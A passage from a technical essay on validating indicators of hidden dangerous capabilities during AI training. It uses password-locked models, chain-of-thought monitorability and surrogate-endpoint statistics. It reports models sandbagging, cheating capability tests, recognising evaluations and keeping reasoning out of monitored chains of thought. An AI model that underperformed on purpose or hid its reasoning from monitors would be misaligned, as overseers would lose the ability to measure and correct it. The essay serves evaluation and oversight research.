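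In the example, suppose 20 of the 800 models without the capability pass the test by cheating, and indicator A gives an alarm on one of them. The test now counts 120 models as capable, and A appears to have missed 29 of them. Its apparent miss rate rises from 10 to 24 percent because its correct results on 19 of the cheating models are counted as misses.

### Bringing the capability out

The usual way to get closer to T is elicitation, which means trying hard to make a model show what it can do. The simplest method is to write better prompts. Evaluators can also write the first few words of the model's answer, or fine-tune the model on worked examples. In small networks, researchers can sometimes intervene on the internals, as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted everything except the circular algorithm from a network's output.

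To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which they fine-tuned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding version, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers could measure the true ability by entering the password, then try to recover it without the password and compare the two results.

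Fine-tuning worked very well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks that required long answers, such as code or maths solutions, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each demonstration contains less information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the stronger model's true level. Adding more demonstrations did not close the gap if they were often wrong. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model sometimes came reasonably close to one.

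These results suggest that elicitation approximates T well for tasks that people can do or at least grade. It is weakest for abilities beyond those of the people testing the model, because they can't write good demonstrations. These abilities are also among the ones a developer would most want an indicator for.

Locked models could supply the detection rate that the correction above requires, but only if natural hidden capabilities are about as easy to bring out as the locked ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that the earlier locked models were too easy. If almost any method unlocks a model, success shows that the lock was weak, and the method may still fail on a more capable model. But training a stronger lock could destroy the ability it was supposed to hide. Researchers would then blame the elicitation method for failing to recover an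 ability that no longer exists.

Locks also differ in what they change inside the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It uses an ordinary password-locked model and a second one trained further so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. An internal indicator that detected the ability in the first model might well fail on the second, so a fair test would include both.

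Such a test also needs negatives, meaning models with no hidden capability. An indicator could give an alarm on every locked model because it detects the locking, much as Howe's label-free probe largely detected the intervention. One remedy would be to train other models similarly, but on weak answers both with and without the password. These models would have learned to respond to the password, but it would not unlock stronger performance.

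Another limitation of locked models for monitoring training is that they show what a finished model can do, but not when the ability first formed. The model usually acquired the ability in ordinary pretraining, and the researchers hid it afterwards. A developer watching a training run wants to know about an ability that is still forming and has never been visible.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

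If a model fails a test, trains on some examples and then passes, it may have had the ability all along or may have just learned it. Password-locked models are known to have had the ability all along, and several results fit this. One demonstration could unlock the ability to program, and that is far too little to teach it. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that weaker model, so they must have drawn on something besides the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others that had a different password.

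Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that, for other models, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or restores one that was lost. The number of examples is a rough guide, since a model that needs three probably had most of the ability already, while one that needs 100,000 may not have. Comparing the model with a control of similar size that lacks the ability would be a better guide. Suppose ten examples raise the suspect model's score from 10 to 60 percent and the control's from 10 to 20 percent. About 10 points of the suspect model's gain could be ordinary learning, and the other 40 would suggest that it had a head start. That head start might still come from related skills rather than the ability itself, the same ambiguity as in Lam-Muir's eight epochs.

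Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it hardly matters for some decisions. If a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can give it a dangerous ability by fine-tuning on ten examples, the danger is much the same either way. If the developer only lets people send prompts, an ability that needs fine-tuning is less of a concern. What a model can do when prompted and what it can do after fine-tuning are different true endpoints, and an indicator can be valid for one and not the other. This happened with pretraining loss when weight decay changed.

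So T must specify the amount of fine-tuning, as in "solves half the problems after fine-tuning on 50 examples". Otherwise, a developer could keep adding examples until an alarm proved right, or stop early enough to make it look false.

### Reasoning that leaves less of a trace

Evaluators have also been able to check a low score by reading the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. It may show whether the model tried and failed, held back, or suspected a test. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this check is becoming less reliable.

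In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

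*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and a test can't precisely measure the ability of a model that almost completes it.

A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without writing it down can probably do other reasoning that way too. An evaluator who finds no sign of a skill in the written reasoning therefore has less reason to conclude that the model didn't use it.

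Models also often recognise tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. An evaluator can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, although Mythos may not have changed its answers in any run.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study from November, found that models reasoned better without writing if their base model had a lower perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what to put in the chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026),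 by the blogger draganover, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. Developers work hard to lower pretraining loss, and this may therefore make one of their checks on T worse.

Evaluators care about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. The OpenAI study calls its two measures, unwritten reasoning and controllability, "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relation depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the evaluation used to test the monitor. A rise in controllability is a reason to check the monitor again, but it doesn't show by itself that the monitor has become worse.

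In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to omit the content, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

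A test's detection rate may fall from one generation of models to the next, which can make an unchanged indicator look worse. If the test in the earlier example had detected 80 percent of capable models instead of half, indicator A's apparent false-alarm rate would have been 9 percent. If that rate then rose to 14 percent in the next generation, a developer might conclude that the indicator was getting worse and raise its threshold, even though only the test's detection rate had changed.

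### If training rewards the indicator

An indicator may also become unreliable if training rewards particular values of it. Suppose developers reward a model whenever an indicator of some dangerous capability is low. The model can earn that reward by losing the capability or by keeping it in a form that the indicator doesn't measure, and the reward is the same either way. The earlier relation between the indicator and the capability came from runs that didn't reward the indicator, so it is no longer evidence about runs that do.

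Developers can put this pressure on an indicator without meaning to. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can make a chain of thought less informative, and lists other suspected causes, including reasoning that accidentally leaks into grading. A developer who tries many training recipes and keeps the ones with the best readings can also make an indicator less informative, though more slowly.

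## How a training indicator could be validated

Machine-learning researchers have already tested indicators on a large scale for one true endpoint, the generalisation gap, though it is easy to measure. The gap is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. Theorists have proposed dozens of quantities, mostly computed from the finished weights, that should predict the gap without any new examples. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 of them on more than 10,000 small image classifiers.

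### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

The main experiment used 2,187 networks, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its training loss reached 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

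Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure can do well on this for a bad reason. In their example, a measure that uses only a network's depth, and orders networks of equal depth at random, gets a τ of 0.36. When they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged over the seven settings, the same measure got 0.11.

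A further score uses conditional mutual information:

K = the lowest value of I(V_S; V_T | U) / H(V_T | U) over the choices of U.

For a pair of networks, V_S records which has the higher measure and V_T records which has the larger gap. U holds the values of up to two settings. H is how uncertain V_T is once U is known, and I is how much of that uncertainty V_S removes. K is 0 if, for some choice of settings, knowing their values leaves the measure with no further information about which network has the larger gap, and 1 if the measure always determines which network does. A measure that ordered 63 percent of pairs correctly, whatever the settings, would have a K of about 0.05.

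| Measure | τ, all pairs | τ, one setting at a time | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.036 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 |
| The true gap plus random error | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.050 |

Sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, performed about as well as an estimate of the true generalisation gap with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output. The spectral bound depends on how far each layer can stretch its input. In theory, a low spectral bound should go with a small gap, but in practice networks with high values generalised better. K ignores whether the relation is positive or negative, so the spectral bound scores higher on K than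 the path norm does.

K resembles the Prentice criterion in that both test whether two of S, T and Z are still related once the third is fixed. The Prentice criterion requires that T no longer depend on the recipe once the surrogate is fixed, so I(T; Z | S) = 0, whereas Jiang and colleagues require that T still be related to the surrogate once part of the recipe is fixed, so I(S; T | Z) > 0. A bad surrogate can pass their test. Under both recipe A and recipe C, the capability was more common in runs where the indicator crossed its threshold, yet switching from A to C made the capability more common without moving the indicator. Jiang and colleagues don't test for this failure. They assume that the settings affect the gap only through some measure, and they look for that measure. One could test the Prentice criterion on the same networks by, for example, comparing networks with equal sharpness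 and checking whether the gap still depended on depth.

### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to this averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure that predicts the wrong direction for 5 of 100 recipe changes has an average error of only 5 percent, but it will mislead anyone who makes one of those five changes. They therefore judged each measure by its worst result. They compared recipes that differed in one setting, with ten seeds of each, and counted how often the measure and the generalization gap moved in opposite directions. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one recipe change.

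This is close to a test of trial-level surrogacy, although it counts only the direction of each effect. Judging a measure by the worst of thousands of comparisons is a very strict standard, and a developer would probably learn more from the results for each type of change. Most measures worked well for changes in the amount of training data, and norm-based measures did best for changes in learning rate. Almost every measure did poorly for changes in depth, but nearly all of the failures for one of the better measures came from one of the two image datasets.

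Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the gap hardly changed, because the direction of the change would be mostly noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 changes of width. The filter is reasonable for checking directions, but a safety monitor must also not raise an alarm when nothing has changed, and the discarded comparisons are the ones that would reveal false alarms.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested for this problem and found it. On small training sets, switching an image classifier from one standard optimiser to another, at the same learning rate, changed its path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely changed the test error. Cutting the learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back to 100,000 or more. They also found the opposite failure in a measure that was much less sensitive to the optimiser. It gave nearly the same values for three image datasets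 of very different difficulty, so it missed a large change in T.

Sharpness has had a mixed record since 2019. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) recounts two of the main objections: networks that behave identically can differ greatly in sharpness, and a 2023 study found only a weak relation between sharpness and generalisation in modern architectures. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut an image classifier's accuracy from 81 to 61 percent while its sharpness kept falling. That result comes from a single seed, but *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found something similar in the language model GPT-2 across 36 combinations of settings. With AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, sharper models tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what a developer would have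 expected from the 2019 results.

### A study design

To validate an indicator for a hidden capability, a developer should first write down what T is and which recipe changes the indicator will be used to evaluate. For example, T might be the share of 200 hacking problems that a model solves after fine-tuning on 50 worked solutions, and the recipe changes might be new mixtures of training text.

Suppose the developer tries 20 new mixtures with 5 seeds each, and also trains 20 seeds of the old recipe, making 120 small models. If T varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, each estimate of ΔT has a standard error of 0.05. The old recipe gets extra seeds because every comparison uses its average. If that average were 0.03 too low on T, the estimated rise in T would be 0.03 too high for all 20 mixtures. T would then seem to rise even when S stays the same, which would wrongly count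 against the indicator. Some of the mixtures also have to raise T substantially, since harmless changes can't show whether S would respond to a dangerous one.

If S and T come from the same runs, a lucky seed can raise both. The same problem made the small centres in the eye trial look like better evidence than they were. The developer can avoid it by measuring S on half the seeds of every recipe and T on the other half, though the averages will be noisier.

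The people who test for T should not know the value of S. Testers have to decide when to stop trying to bring out a hidden capability, and they will probably try harder if they know that an alarm has gone off. This would make the indicator look better than it is.

The study also needs runs in which the capability cannot form, like Howe's manufactured negatives. The most useful are those that move the indicator for some other reason. Zhang and Louis provide an extreme case. For networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of their weights, they prove that two different training schedules can give the same predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. If an indicator differs between two such runs, the difference can't reflect what the models do when prompted. (It might still reflect how easily they can be fine-tuned.)

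Next, the developer freezes the rule, including the layer, the prompts, the checkpoint and the threshold, and tests it on recipes that played no part in choosing it. Rerunning old recipes with new seeds is not enough. Ideally the developer holds out a whole kind of change, such as every mixture that contains text written by other models. Reporting the errors separately for each kind of change, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, makes it possible to see failures that would be hidden in a good average.

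### What an unchanged indicator can rule out

Suppose the study finds that, across many recipe changes,

ΔT = 0.8 × ΔS + residual,

where S and T both run from 0 to 1 and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.05. The residual is the part of a recipe's effect on T that S doesn't predict. If it follows a normal distribution, about 95 percent of recipe changes lie within 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098 of the line. For now, ignore any error in estimating these numbers.

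The developer can conclude that T has risen if the lower edge of this band is above zero. That requires 0.8 × ΔS to be more than 0.098, so ΔS has to be above about 0.12. This minimum ΔS is called the surrogate threshold effect, which cancer researchers use to show that a treatment works.

A safety decision depends on the upper end of the predicted range for the rise in T. Suppose the developer can tolerate a rise of up to 0.15. To rule out a larger rise, 0.8 × ΔS + 0.098 must be less than 0.15, so ΔS must be below 0.065. If ΔS is between 0.065 and 0.12, T may have risen by more than the developer can tolerate, or may not have risen at all.

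When S doesn't change, the upper edge is 0.098, so the developer can't use an unchanged indicator to certify a tolerance smaller than that. S would have to fall by 0.06 before the developer could rule out a rise of more than 0.05. Training more models wouldn't help, because the residual is real variation between recipes. The developer would need a better indicator or a narrower class of recipe changes.

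The band also leaves 2.5 percent of recipe changes above its upper edge. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless investigation, the developer should accept only 1 percent above that edge, which lowers the limit on ΔS from 0.065 to 0.042.

With few recipe changes, the developer also has to allow for error in the fitted line and in the estimated scatter around it. The half-width of the band becomes

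t × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/n + (ΔS − m)² / ((n − 1)v)),

where n is the number of recipe changes in the study, and m and v are the mean and variance of their effects on S. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 and is larger when n is small. The table assumes that the effects on S had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the fitted line and scatter came out the same as before.

| Recipe changes in the study | T has risen if ΔS is above | A rise over 0.15 is excluded if ΔS is below | Smallest tolerance that an unchanged S can certify |
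|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No possible value | −0.033 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.035 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 0.141 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.060 | 0.102 |
| Unlimited | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

With five recipe changes, the indicator is almost useless. The developer could not conclude from any rise in S that T had risen, and could rule out a rise of 0.15 in T only if S fell. Increasing the number of recipe changes from 5 to 20 helps much more than increasing it from 20 to 50.

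The effect of the new recipe on S is also only an estimate. If S varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer trains the old and new recipes with five seeds each, the smallest tolerance in the last row rises from 0.098 to 0.110. Using more seeds would reduce this increase.

### Combining indicators in an index

A developer with many weak indicators may do better by combining them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 pairs, each combining a sharpness measure with a complexity measure, in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well across a range of settings, but some failures remained.

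One such combination is the value of T that a regression predicts from all the measurements, which medical statisticians call a surrogate index. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, applied the idea to antibody measurements in COVID-19 vaccine trials. They show that, under certain conditions, no other way of reducing the measurements to a single number gives better trial-level surrogacy.

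Suppose a regression on past runs gives

index = 0.05 + 0.5 × (probe score) + 0.3 × (circuit score).

A new recipe raises the average probe score by 0.10 and lowers the average circuit score by 0.05, so the index rises by 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035. If the two scores together met the Prentice criterion, we could conclude that T will also rise by 0.035. Earlier methods based on surrogate indices make an assumption of this kind. Stijven and Gilbert instead treat the index as one more candidate surrogate. For each past trial, they calculate the treatment's effects on the index and on T, then examine how closely the two effects are related.

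Both the combination of 80 statistics from worked solutions and the monitor that used seven persona-like directions are close to surrogate indices. But one unreliable component can make the total unreliable, as the weight norm did in Howe's combined rule for grokking. A developer should therefore check how each component, as well as the total, behaves under new training recipes.

Stijven and Gilbert are unusually explicit about the limits of such results. Their method treats the available trials as a random sample from a population, which in their example is every late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trial that could have taken place in 2020 and 2021. A surrogate that works in that population may fail for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against a new variant. The assumption of random sampling is even more doubtful for training recipes. Developers try changes they expect to improve the model,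 often building on the last success, so their past changes are not a random sample of what they will try next.

### Applying the indicator to a new recipe

Biostatisticians have published five criteria for using a surrogate in a new trial, and all of them have a counterpart in training.

The first criterion compares the number of patients a trial would need using the surrogate with the number it would need measuring T directly. In the worked example, S leaves an error of 0.05 no matter how many models the developer trains. If T varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, testing eight models of each recipe directly is just as precise. The indicator is therefore worth using mainly when testing for T is expensive or would give an answer too late.

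The second is that the predicted effects in the earlier trials must span a wider range than the prediction band. If past recipe changes moved S by −0.15 to 0.15, the predicted effects on T span 0.24. The indicator passes with unlimited recipe changes, where the band is 0.196 wide, but narrowly fails with ten, where the band is about 0.242 wide.

Statisticians who use these criteria usually force the fitted line through zero, so that no effect on S implies no effect on T. They do this partly so that the result doesn't depend on which of two treatments they call the control. For a safety monitor, that implication needs to be tested rather than assumed, so a developer should estimate the intercept, even though this makes the band somewhat wider.

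The other three criteria concern the treatment and what happens to patients afterwards. One is that the new treatment should work by a similar mechanism to the old ones. In training, this would rule out using an indicator validated on data mixtures to judge a new reinforcement learning method.

Patients should also receive similar care after doctors measure the surrogate. For a model, the counterpart of this care is whatever happens to it after the developer reads the indicator. If past models went through light fine-tuning and the new one will go through months of reinforcement learning, the old relation between S and T may no longer hold.

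Finally, there should be little risk of serious harm that begins after the measurement. An indicator read halfway through pretraining can't rule out a capability that forms in the second half. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can keep training the model indefinitely.

These criteria fit the regulators' practice of accepting a biomarker only for a stated context of use. An addition to the FDA-NIH glossary, the BEST Resource's *Contents of a Biomarker Description* (2020), also asks for a description that identifies the biomarker, explains why it is biologically plausible and gives the method of measurement. For the previous-token head, a statement along these lines might read:

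*The highest previous-token score of any first-layer head, measured on a fixed set of random sequences. Use it to decide when to start testing two-layer language models for copying, if the new recipe differs from the old one only in learning rate or batch size. Do not use it after a change of data or architecture, or as a reason to skip the test.*

An indicator might be good enough for deciding when to start a test long before it is good enough for deciding to skip one.

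Even in medicine, surrogates often aren't validated rigorously. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a report from a professional society for health economics, finds that few submissions to the agencies that assess new treatments used the rigorous validation methods available.

In AI, the evidence comes mostly from research on small or open models, such as Howe's forecasts and the tests of the seven-direction monitor. It doesn't show whether any frontier developer has released or stopped a model because of an internal indicator.

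### When there is only one run

A frontier developer can't train 120 versions of its largest model. König and colleagues describe three ways to learn about a training run that nobody can repeat, and all three could help validate an indicator.

One way to validate an indicator is to run the whole study on small models and extrapolate. The developer still chooses which recipe each model gets, which is the main strength of an experiment. But small models alone can't show that the relation between S and T stays the same at a larger scale, so the developer also has to measure both at a few larger sizes. A slope of 0.8 at three sizes is some reason to expect 0.8 at the next, but if the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.6, the developer shouldn't use the average to predict the next.

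Another way to validate an indicator is to compare models that other people have already trained. These can be as large as the target model, but their developers didn't choose the training recipes at random. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example of a confounder. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data to suit the benchmarks, so gains from the data may be wrongly attributed to the architecture. Similarly, any indicator that has drifted over the years will correlate with capability across public models, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Pooling many model families gives a larger sample, but the relation between the indicator and capability may differ from one family to another.

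The third approach is to conduct many small experiments within a single training run. Researchers studying memorisation treat the inclusion of each document in the training data as an experimental treatment. A developer could adapt this by inventing 200 small, harmless skills, such as translating into made-up codes, and adding examples of a random half of them to the training data. The developer would then check whether the indicator rises for those 100 skills and stays flat for the rest. This would give an estimate of both misses and false alarms at full scale, without a second run.

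However, all 200 skills share the same weights, so learning one code may make the next easier, or may help with a code that was never in the data. König and colleagues call this interference and say that researchers have given it little attention. The inserted examples might also affect the model's other abilities. In the work they review, the drop in accuracy from inserting test data ranged from almost nothing to 5 percent.

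Even without interference, the experiment would cover only that run's recipe. It could show that the indicator detects small, deliberately taught skills in a very large model, but not how the indicator behaves under a different recipe or whether it would detect a dangerous skill that the model put together from many parts of its training data. The developer could use small models to study changes of recipe, and the inserted skills to check that the indicator still works at full scale. König and colleagues recommend using several approaches in parallel, since each has different weaknesses. They also warn that the weaknesses add up when one study's conclusion depends on all the approaches, as it would if the developer used a slope from small models to interpret a reading from the large one.
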